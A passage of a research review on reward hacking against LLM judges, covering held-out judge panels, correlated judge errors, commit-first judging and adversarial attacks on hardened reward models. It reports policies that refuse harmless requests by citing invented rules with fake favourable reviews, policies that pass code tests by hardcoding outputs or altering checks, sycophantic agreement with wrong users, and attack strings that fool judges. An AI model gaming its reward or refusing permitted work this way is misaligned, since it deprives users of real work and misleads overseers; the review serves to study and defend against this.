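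The experts graded answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained policies, so this comparison has the same weakness as any test on fixed outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a judge's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. With expert labels for a sample of those outputs, a developer could measure the same rates for the panel.

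Cost limits how often a developer can use a panel. Yang and colleagues report that their stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Training in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs required about a million gradings (12,519 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt on each of five passes). A panel of three judges grading 300 answers at each of 20 checkpoints would require 18,000. If each panel grading cost 20 times as much as a training grading, the panel would add about 36% to the cost of the training judge, and a single held-out judge would add about 12%.

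Evaluating only the final checkpoint would have taken much less compute, but it would have hidden the HealthBench reversal, because the weak-judge policy still finished well above its starting score.

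## When the held-out judge is fooled too

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel exposed the weak training judge because its members did not make the same mistakes as that judge. Every held-out judge depends on this difference. If its errors are independent of the training judge's, it accepts an exploit no more often than any other bad output, so the gap between the two judges' scores widens as the exploit spreads. If the judges share a weakness, training against one also produces outputs that fool the other, and both scores rise.

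On tasks with known answers, a developer can test this assumption by measuring the held-out judge's false-positive rate before and after training. If the errors are independent, the rate should stay about the same.

### A policy that fooled its gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, describes a case in which both scores rose and the answers were useless. The experiment follows Gao and colleagues' synthetic design, with an LLM judge in place of the gold reward model:

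1. GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge, scored answers to a wide range of user requests from 0 to 9.
2. Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict these scores. Some gave a score immediately. Others reasoned in writing first, which they learned by imitating the gold judge's own reasoning and then by reinforcement learning.
3. These smaller judges supplied the reward for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which trained for up to 1,200 steps.
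4. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

When the training judge did not reason, the gold judge detected the exploitation. Most policies reached the maximum training score of 9 while their gold scores fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but all of these policies were heavily exploiting their judge by the end of training.

When the training judge was a 4- or 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Someone looking only at the gold score would conclude that reasoning had fixed the problem.

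Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused a harmless request, cited a made-up rule forbidding it, and added text imitating a favourable review of the refusal. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a high score. This is hidden displacement, because the hardened training judge led the policy to an exploit that the gold judge also rewarded.

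Policies had tried to manipulate their judges in preliminary runs, so Liu and colleagues had already added a rule and formatting safeguards against such outputs to the gold judge's prompt. After they found the new exploit, they changed the prompt's format, content and structure, targeted the pattern directly, and put further rules in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. The gold judge still failed to detect the exploit.

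The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI o3's 92.4% and 86.8%. This policy's outputs included requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's.

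### What made the gold judge vulnerable

The judges' accuracy on fixed answers does not explain which policies fooled the gold judge. The table gives each training judge's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
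| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led policies to high gold scores. One explanation is that this judge also picked up the gold judge's blind spots, so an exploit of one worked on the other. Another is that simple tricks were less likely to fool it, so the policy kept searching until it found one that works on many judges. GPT-4.1's errors favour the second explanation, since GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges. But OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so they may share weaknesses.

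The result may also depend on the model the policy was trained from. The policies trained from Qwen models performed worse than the one trained from Llama, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models.

Researchers still use both fooled judges as outside evaluators. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses GPT-OSS-120B. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) rescored its policies with GPT-4.1 and concluded that its gains were robust to the choice of judge. Nothing suggests that these policies exploited a judge, but a high score from either GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-4.1 can't rule that out.

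### Errors that carry over to other model families

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested the independence assumption directly, using grade-school maths problems with known answers. A small Qwen3 model answered each training problem four times and then judged its own answers without seeing the solution. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. An exact-match check on the final answer, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor, recorded true accuracy but never influenced the reward.

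Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The total exploitation rate therefore grew from about half of all outputs to nearly three-quarters. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded exact matches instead. Accuracy rose by three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

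Zhou then gave the same answers to judges not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

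The rates for all four held-out judges rose, which would not have happened if the judges' errors were independent. The smallest rise was nine points, for Llama. The table shows the run with the mildest results. Averaged over three runs, the three-judge panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training.

Length does not explain the effect, because the wrong answers that passed were shorter after training than before. According to Zhou, these answers looked well organised but contained arithmetic errors. Judges from different companies evidently accept many of the same mistakes.

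The low accuracy was partly Zhou's choice. The instructions kept the policy from reasoning at length, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it is small when a policy is usually right. When the policy could reason and got 84% of problems right, the gap after training was nine points. But even without such instructions, accuracy is low on hard tasks. On recent programming problems, a small Qwen model that reasoned freely was right about 30% of the time. When its own judge picked the best of 16 programs, the share of picks the judge approved was 59 points higher than the share that passed the tests.

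Zhou repeated the maths experiment with a Gemma policy judging itself, and the judge's pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

### How correlated errors defeat a panel

Suppose three judges each accept 20% of bad outputs, and a panel accepts an output only if all three do. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of bad outputs.

Suppose that the judges all give the same verdict on a share *ρ* of bad outputs and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then *ρ*, and the panel accepts 0.2*ρ* + 0.008(1 − *ρ*) of bad outputs. Other patterns of error with the same correlation would give somewhat different acceptance rates.

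| Correlation | Accepted by all three | Accepted by at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.21 | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| 0.39 | 8.3% | 14.1% |
| 0.60 | 12.3% | 16.2% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. They also found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39. With that correlation, the unanimous panel in this example accepts ten times as many bad outputs as a panel of independent judges would.

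Unanimous agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which examines whether AI agents take improper shortcuts, a person checked 23 cases on which two frontier judges agreed and confirmed 18 of the verdicts. These cases were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the judges' usual accuracy is probably higher.

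These figures describe ordinary outputs, and judges do worse once a model has been trained against one of them. Before training, Zhou's three-judge panel accepted 44% of wrong answers, when 24% would be expected if the judges' errors were independent. After training, it accepted 55%, when 47% would be expected. The judges' tendency to err on the same answers therefore explains only eight points of the 55%. The larger problem is that training against one judge raised the error rates of all three, so a panel's error rate measured before training understates its error rate afterwards.

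Using the whole panel as the training judge did not help. The policy learned to satisfy all three members, and the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Changing the judge's procedure worked much better than adding judges. Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem independently and reject the answer if uncertain, but the judge could already see the policy's answer, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing the two. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still visible.

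A judge that has committed to its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake. If it reaches its answer independently, its false-positive rate can't exceed the rate at which it gets the problems wrong. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems without help, so the limit is 7%. The first prompt's rate of 71.9% is about ten times that, so the answer the judge was shown must have influenced its supposedly independent solution.

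Blind solving hides the policy's answer until the judge has finished its own solution. In Zhou's tests, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used blind solving as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method kept the policy from exploiting the judge, but it did not improve the policy's accuracy.

The remedy fails if the judge can't do the task. In Zhou's programming experiment, committing first made the smallest judge easier to exploit, because most of its own programs were wrong. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. In each run, a model wrote 96 short programs over 12 rounds, and the two best from each round guided the next. Half of a program's score came from the judge and half from tests. Separate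 hidden tests showed whether high-scoring programs worked.

| Task | High-scoring but wrong, ordinary judge | High-scoring but wrong, judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Having the judge write its own solution first eliminated the error because that solution was correct. But on the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input, and the search favoured programs that matched it.

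Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve a few tasks beforehand and checking its solutions against hidden tests, which cost about 15 pence for this judge. The judge failed the duration task in all three attempts and the interval task in two of three, so its success on the interval task may have involved some luck. The study covers only four small tasks with two main runs of each, but it suggests that a developer should test the judge on the task itself instead of relying on its general ability.

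Two models can also make the same mistake independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. A blind solver can accept wrong answers for the same reason.

The larger limit is that the method needs an answer to match. Two good replies to a worried patient may share hardly a sentence, so the judge can't check one by matching it exactly against its own. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or executable tests instead. Few developers seem to use the method even where it would work. Gozel examined 24 suitable default judge configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found none that made the judge commit first. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem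 with the answer already in view.

### Checks that do not share the weakness

An exact answer key is the best check where one exists. Software tests are less dependable because they cover only the inputs someone thought to include. In Gozel's interval task, every program passed all the scoring tests, none of which contained a case where the faulty and correct versions gave different results. A judge may be little help in filling such gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) asked one strong model to tell its own correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the tests. Given one program of each kind, the model would rank the correct one higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

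For open-ended tasks, human experts are the main alternative. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, compared automated and human ratings of the same trained policy. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the model grading each plan against a rubric. Then 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours on 100 research goals, comparing the plans the model wrote before and after training.

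The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, and their average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They also judged that the plans met 79.8% of rubric items, up from 73.8%, a relative gain of 8%. When a jury of three frontier models graded plans in machine learning, medicine and other sciences, the relative gains were 10% to 15%. Both the human and automated grades improved, but the sizes of the gains are harder to compare because the experts marked items leniently, which left less room for improvement.

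The experts also found faults that the training judge had rewarded. They preferred the trained model's plans in only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on clarity. During training, the model's own grades for cost and effort had improved, while Claude Sonnet 4, a held-out judge, had correctly given worse ones.

Goel and colleagues could afford the human study only once, in one field. They tested a checkpoint from step 100 because the held-out judge's overall score began to diverge from the training judge's around step 120. The experts' approval therefore doesn't extend to later checkpoints, where exploitation was more likely.

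An LLM judge and human raters can produce similar average win rates even when they often disagree on individual cases. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two researchers preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of 200 cases, and the LLM judge did so in 68.5%. Each researcher agreed with the judge on about three-quarters of the cases. The sample mixed checkpoints from the whole of training, so we can't tell from it whether the judge became less reliable towards the end.

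*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) did look for such a change. An expert agreed with the judge on 62 of 80 pairs of replies, and agreement fell as training continued. The paper attributes the decline to the replies becoming more alike and harder to rank. An exploit that fooled only the judge would produce the same decline, so someone would have to read the disputed replies to tell which had happened.

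Raters should not know which policy wrote an answer, at what point in training it was written, or how the judge scored it, because they may otherwise see the improvement they expect. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) hid all three from the people who rated 150 of its outputs.

People can be fooled as well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The raters had only a few minutes per answer, for example 3 to 10. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the experiments. After correcting one experiment, they found no support for the original claim, though they acknowledge that their evidence is not comprehensive. The original study also trained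 models on true correctness, and correctness increased while human approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval from hurried raters is therefore a poor substitute for expert checking.

The easiest check is to read the outputs that the judges score highest, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered that their best policy was refusing to work. If 5% of the top-scored outputs contain an exploit, someone who reads 60 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Estimating how common exploits are overall requires a random sample. Even if a reader finds none in 100 random outputs, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

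These calculations assume that the reader recognises an exploit on sight. A refusal to write an ordinary essay is easy to spot. But if a program wrongly merges two neighbouring intervals, a reader who doesn't work through the code may find it as convincing as the judge did.

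## Attacking the judge again after it has been hardened

Reading a policy's outputs, or scoring them with other judges, can reveal an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it. A developer can also look for exploits without training a policy, by giving the hardened judge bad answers and counting how many it accepts. What the count shows depends on where the bad answers come from:

- In a test with known exploits, they are the answers the developer used to harden the judge.
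- In a test with unseen exploits of known kinds, they are new answers from the same sort of source as the training examples.
- In an adaptive attack, someone searches for answers that fool the hardened judge itself, so the search can find whatever the hardening missed.

Tests with known exploits and tests with unseen exploits of known kinds are both static, because the testers choose all the answers before trying any on the hardened judge.

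Passing a test with known exploits shows little, because a judge can learn to reject those exploits and remain as easy to fool with others. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) retrained Omni-Judge, an open judge of maths answers built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to reject 265 short strings of text. This cut the share of problems on which at least one of the strings fooled it from 99.1% to zero. But strings they had found using other model families fooled the retrained judge on 32.3% of problems, compared with 30.4% before retraining.

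### Ten strings and a longer list

Master-RM, the judge that Zhao and colleagues hardened, passed a harder test. They trained it on the opening sentences of model-written solutions and tested it on ten other strings, such as punctuation marks and stock openers. They had checked that none of the ten was in the training data. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted these strings 0.1% of the time on average, and it accepted no string on more than 2.9% of the problems in any of five benchmarks.

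Li and colleagues tried a much larger set of strings on the same judge. At least one string worked on about 2% of the problems in two benchmarks and on 9% to 10% in two others. The ten original strings worked on almost none of the problems in the same test.

Part of this increase comes from how Li and colleagues count. A problem counts as a failure if any string in the set works on it, so adding strings can only raise the rate. When Llama-3.3-70B judged competition maths problems, the single most effective string worked on 32.7% of them, the top ten together covered 61.5%, and all 936 covered 99.9%. A policy would have to learn which string works on which problem to earn reward on 99.9% of them, so the rate for a single string is closer to what it could easily exploit.

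Some of the acceptances may also be correct. About 4% of the strings tried on Omni-Judge contained the right answer to some test problem, usually a single digit. Li and colleagues removed such matches from one of their later tests but do not mention doing so here.

Comparing Master-RM with a similar judge, Qwen2.5-RLVR, avoids most of these difficulties. Both have the same base model and the same 160,000 ordinary training examples, but only Master-RM was also trained on the 20,000 opening sentences that Zhao and colleagues added. Qwen2.5-RLVR had an average false-positive rate of 1.1% on the ten strings, so the added sentences cut the rate by about nine-tenths. They made almost no difference on the larger set of strings, where at least one string worked on an average of 6.2% of problems for Qwen2.5-RLVR and 5.8% for Master-RM.

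### Retraining Omni-Judge

To test a defence of their own, Li and colleagues kept the strings for training and testing apart. They ran an automated search on six general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Omni-Judge is a Llama model, so they trained it only on the 265 strings from the Llama models and tested it on 572 others from the Qwen and Gemma models. They also used different questions for training and testing. (An appendix gives much larger pools, of 17,484 and 34,480 strings, which may be counts before filtering.)

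Half of the 10,000 training examples were correct answers labelled "yes". The rest were labelled "no" and consisted of strings alone, strings inside plausible sentences, and ordinary wrong answers. Without the ordinary wrong answers, a judge could learn to reject the strings and check nothing else.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the strings from a pool of 265, which is divided into nine classes. The naive method draws strings at random from the whole pool. Two classes contain 230 of the strings and five others have only two each, so each of these five rare classes makes up less than 1% of the strings drawn. The stratified method picks a class at random and then a string within it, which raises the share of each rare class to 11%.

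The table shows the share of problems on which at least one test string fooled Omni-Judge. AIME, MATH and GSM8K are maths benchmarks, while MultiRLVR covers many subjects.

| Retraining | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | MultiRLVR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 23.3% | 62.3% | 34.0% | 30.4% |
| Naive | 2.3% | 14.7% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 32.3% |
| Stratified | 2.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |

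Naive retraining cut the rate by more than a third on MATH and GSM8K but doubled it on MultiRLVR, so the averages, 30.4% and 32.3%, are close. Almost all the failures on MultiRLVR came from strings that imitate the heading above the reference answer in the judge's prompt, a class with two examples in the training pool. Retraining therefore made the judge harder to fool with common kinds of string but more vulnerable to this rare kind.

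Stratified retraining reduced the average to 10.0%, and the retrained judge still accepted every correct answer in the test. However, the result is sensitive to which strings are used for training. Training on ten strings spread across the classes gave 4.0%, and training on 50 gave 99.9%. Training on the ten strings that had worked on the most problems gave 98.2%. Each figure comes from retraining the judge only once. Li and colleagues also compared all these methods on the same test strings, which favours whichever method suits those strings.

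They therefore ran the search again on two of the original models and kept 3,954 new strings. At least one of these fooled the stratified judge on 12.3% of problems and the naive judge on 31.0%, so the advantage of stratification was not limited to the first test strings. But the new strings were exploits of known kinds, because the search used the same method on the same models and did not target weaknesses in the hardened judges.

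A hardened version of another judge, Qwen3-30B, did worse on the new strings, with its rate rising from 0.4% on the first test set to 10.3%. The new list was about nine times as long, which explains some of the increase, but a developer who had stopped after the first test would have thought this judge almost impossible to fool.

### Searching for weaknesses in the hardened judge

Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, using each hardened judge's own predictions to generate candidate strings. The hardened Omni-Judge accepted none of 50 candidates, the hardened Qwen3-30B accepted none of 807, and the hardened Qwen2.5-RLVR accepted 18 of 685.

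One of those 18 was a correct answer in a different format, and two were ordinary judging mistakes. The other 15 imitated the heading above the reference answer. Li and colleagues leave these 15 out of their main count because they regard them as a separate kind of attack that cleaning the input could stop. This seems inconsistent with their own defence, which includes such strings as one of its nine classes. A policy that used these strings would also receive undeserved reward, so a total exploitation rate should include them.

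The result for Omni-Judge is very weak evidence that hardening worked. With only 50 candidates, the true success rate could be as high as 6%. More importantly, a similar search had hardly worked on Omni-Judge before hardening, so the result can't show that hardening made a difference. That earlier search produced 526 strings that the judge accepted, but 491 of them contained a correct answer, and each of the remaining 35 worked on only one problem.

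The search had worked very well on the original Qwen3-30B, so its failure after hardening is better evidence that the defence holds. But it missed some remaining weaknesses, since the hardened judge still had a 10.3% failure rate on the strings from other models. The search relied on the judge's own predictions, which retraining had changed, so the defence may have made the search less effective as well as fixing flaws.

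### Training a policy to attack

A stronger attacker can learn from its failures. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe a method called Adv-RM that trains a language model to attack. They applied it to reward models that return only a number, and it works in rounds:

1. An attacking policy writes answers, and two reward models score them. One is the target.
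2. The policy earns a high reward when the target scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers and the other model scores it very low. The disagreement serves as a sign that the answer is bad.
3. Bukharin and colleagues keep the answers that produce unusually large disagreements. They pair each with an ordinary answer and label the ordinary one as better.
4. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data and train a new reward model from scratch.
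5. They attack the new model in the same way.

The attack was very effective against undefended models. On every test prompt in a synthetic experiment with a gold reward model, it found answers that the target scored above average and the gold model scored about two standard deviations below average. Human raters confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks on three large, widely used reward models had succeeded. The exploits included repeating the prompt, inserting nonsense into a long answer and leaving out punctuation.

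Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds of retraining, when the attack no longer worked. By then, this attacker, with this amount of training, could no longer find answers that the target scored highly and the other model scored poorly. The attacker gets little reward for an answer that both models overrate, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such answers. In the synthetic experiment, the two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training data, so they probably shared many errors, as the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did.

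Whether an attack appears to have stopped working also depends on who checks the answers. Of the attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, one of the three large reward models, human raters confirmed 83%, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues note that the attacks may fool the LLM evaluators too. They used DeepSeek-R1 to track the success rate over the rounds of retraining, so some of the later attacks may have succeeded without being counted.

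They then trained ordinary policies on the hardened reward models. Training could continue without reward hacking for three times as many steps according to the paper's introduction, or two to three times as many according to its results section. In the synthetic experiment, the policies' peak quality rose only slightly. Judged by the gold-reward curves, a longer run with nearly the same peak looks more like a delay than a lasting improvement. The process, including the attacks, took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

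Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM on tasks where policies tend to cheat. In one, a policy could pass visible software tests by writing in the expected outputs or altering the checks. They report these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Policy | Cheating on code | Giving in to a user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
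| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 34.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 56.9% | 67.6% |
| Reward model hardened with Adv-RM | 36.4% | 47.6% |

Adv-RM prevented about two-fifths of the increase in cheating on code and three-fifths of the increase in giving in to users. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining increases to biases that the two reward models share from their training data, which lead them to give these exploits similar scores. Bukharin and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation.

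The comparison needs some caution because Beigi and colleagues were promoting their own method, which scored better than Adv-RM on both tasks. They also don't report whether the Adv-RM attack had stopped working before they trained the policies. If it hadn't, the results would show that Adv-RM left many exploits in place, but would be weaker evidence about what we can conclude from a failed attack.

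### From a string to a training run

An attack can also succeed without telling a developer much about training. Li and colleagues separate three settings, which support different claims.

In the replacement setting, a string replaces the whole answer. This shows how badly a judge can fail, but not how often a policy would produce such a string. In the append-only setting, the string follows a wrong answer, which is closer to what a policy might write. However, the wrong answers were single sentences with an answer borrowed from another problem, so they were easier to recognise as wrong than a full but mistaken solution might be. In the training setting, a policy learns from the judge's scores without seeing the strings. Only this setting shows whether a policy finds an exploit, and it covers only the weaknesses the policy happens to find.

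The main training experiment used a Qwen policy with half a billion parameters. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 answers. Li and colleagues called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers, or 2.5%. The reward came from either the original Qwen3-30B or a version hardened by naive retraining. They did ten runs with each judge on each dataset.

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
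|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average wrong answers accepted per run, MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Average wrong answers accepted per run, GSM8K | 665 | 27 |
| Correct answers, MATH | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Correct answers, GSM8K | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The averages for the original judge are high partly because a few runs went very badly. In one GSM8K run, the judge accepted 5,629 wrong answers. With the hardened judge, the median fell from 168 to 40 on MATH and from 86 to 17 on GSM8K, so the improvement does not depend only on the worst runs. Ten runs per judge is still a small sample.

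Some runs still failed with the hardened judge. In two of the ten MATH runs, the policy's average answer shrank to fewer than 30 words. In one GSM8K run, the policy ended up producing empty answers. The judge rejected most of them, so the exploit got little reward, but the policy had stopped doing the task.

Most of the exploits that the policies found were unlike the strings from the search. Across the 20 runs with the original judge, 88% of the wrong answers it accepted were empty. Fewer than 2% clearly resembled the imitation chat messages that were common in the search results. These proportions only partly support Li and colleagues' claim that the outputs directly validate their account of the threat. A simple rule against empty answers would have blocked most of the exploitation, although a policy might then have found another exploit.

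Retraining helped with exploits that were not on the list. Accepted empty answers, which Li and colleagues had not targeted, fell from 11,594 to 74. Other accepted wrong answers fell from about 1,600 to about 610, so exploitation didn't simply move from empty answers to other patterns, at least within 500 steps.

Li and colleagues trained policies with the original Omni-Judge, the naively retrained version and the stratified version, but the runs could not show whether either defence worked because the policy did not exploit even the original judge. It never produced the imitation chat messages that fool Omni-Judge, and the judge rejected its empty and wrong answers. The evidence that stratified retraining beats naive retraining therefore comes only from static tests. There is evidence that hardening works in training, but it comes from a different judge that was retrained naively.

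### A strong attack or a relevant one

Someone who doubts a defence can say that a failed attack only shows that the attacker was weak. Someone who doubts the attack can say that a policy would never write anything so strange. Results for three judges before hardening support both objections:

| Judge | At least one string works as the whole answer | At least one string works after a wrong answer | Training |
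|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% of problems | 23% | 8 of 20 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 49% to 99.8%, depending on the dataset | 58% | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0% to 3.8%, depending on the dataset | — | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

A developer choosing between Omni-Judge and General-Verifier based on the string tests would have picked General-Verifier, which failed in every training run. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and when the policy's answer was cut off or missing, it sometimes supplied an answer itself and then approved it. About half of the policy's outputs in these runs were wrong answers that the judge accepted.

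The strings did not expose this weakness because Li and colleagues had found them by searching other models. Ten attacks written for General-Verifier's own prompt format fooled it on 32% of MATH problems, but only 1% of GSM8K problems. Its low score on the strings was already in doubt. Zhao and colleagues found that one of their ten strings fooled it on 66.8% of MATH problems, while Li and colleagues recorded 0% for all ten on the same benchmark. Neither paper explains the difference, but it may come from how each team set up the judge.

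Adv-RM directly compares an artificial attack with ordinary training. Besides their attacker, Bukharin and colleagues trained a normal policy for three times as many steps as gave the best results. By the strict measure, the attacker succeeded on every test prompt and the normal policy on 1.3% of them. The policy's answers were often good, with minor oddities such as too much formatting. The attack had found serious flaws that ordinary training of that length rarely reached.

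Artificial attacks can still be useful as training data. Policies could train for longer against reward models hardened with Adv-RM before the policies' quality declined. The Qwen judge that Li and colleagues hardened with attack strings also rejected empty answers. An attack's success rate is much less useful for predicting what a policy will do. Li and colleagues argue that their strings are realistic because language models give them a fairly high probability, but a particular policy may never try them during training.

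A developer can answer the objection about weak attackers by running the same attack on the original judge with the same budget. If the attack succeeds there but fails on the hardened judge, the failure is some evidence that the defence holds. The developer can also plant a known flaw in the hardened judge to check whether the attacker can still find it. It also helps to use several attackers that work in different ways, because Li and colleagues' search found nothing on a judge that strings from other models could fool.

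The objection about relevance is easier to meet if the search starts from exploits that policies have used. Zhao and colleagues began with openers from their collapsed run and looked for phrases with similar meanings. One of these fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of GSM8K problems. A hardened judge should reject such variants as well as the original phrases. But a search that stays close to old exploits would probably not have found that General-Verifier fills in missing answers.

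## Finding exploits that have moved to new features

An attack on a hardened judge can show which bad outputs the judge accepts, but not which of them a policy will learn to produce. Before training, Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which planted exploits a policy would learn. They then blocked individual exploits to see what the policy learned instead.

### Exposure

Exposure, the rate at which the policy produces a pattern times the rate at which the judge accepts it, is given below as the expected number of rewarded answers in a step of 256. A pattern that the judge almost always accepts can have a lower exposure than one it accepts less often. Lyu and colleagues created two such cases by planting a pair of patterns in each starting policy:

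| Judge | Pattern | Share of answers | Accepted | Exposure | Took hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that advanced methods confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |

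For the claim about advanced methods, the calculation is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. In both cases the pattern with the higher exposure took hold first, including when the researchers repeated each case with a different random seed. The judge accepted the other pattern more often, but the policy produced it only about a quarter as often.

The main experiment used the same policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and seven judges. Before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues planted 14 families of exploits by fine-tuning, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a family's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled the judges. They recorded every exposure in advance, then carried out 36 runs of 300 steps, three of them without planted exploits.

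An exploit took hold in 12 runs, and in each of them the first exploit to do so was the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only two. The 12 runs came from three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. But exposure also predicted the first exploit in six other runs, including the two in the table, and each of those six had a different starting policy.

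### Blocking one exploit

In another four runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated an earlier run with one pattern blocked. A detector rejected every answer that showed the pattern, and the judge scored the rest as before. This imitates a perfect patch, because no answer the detector recognises can earn a reward.

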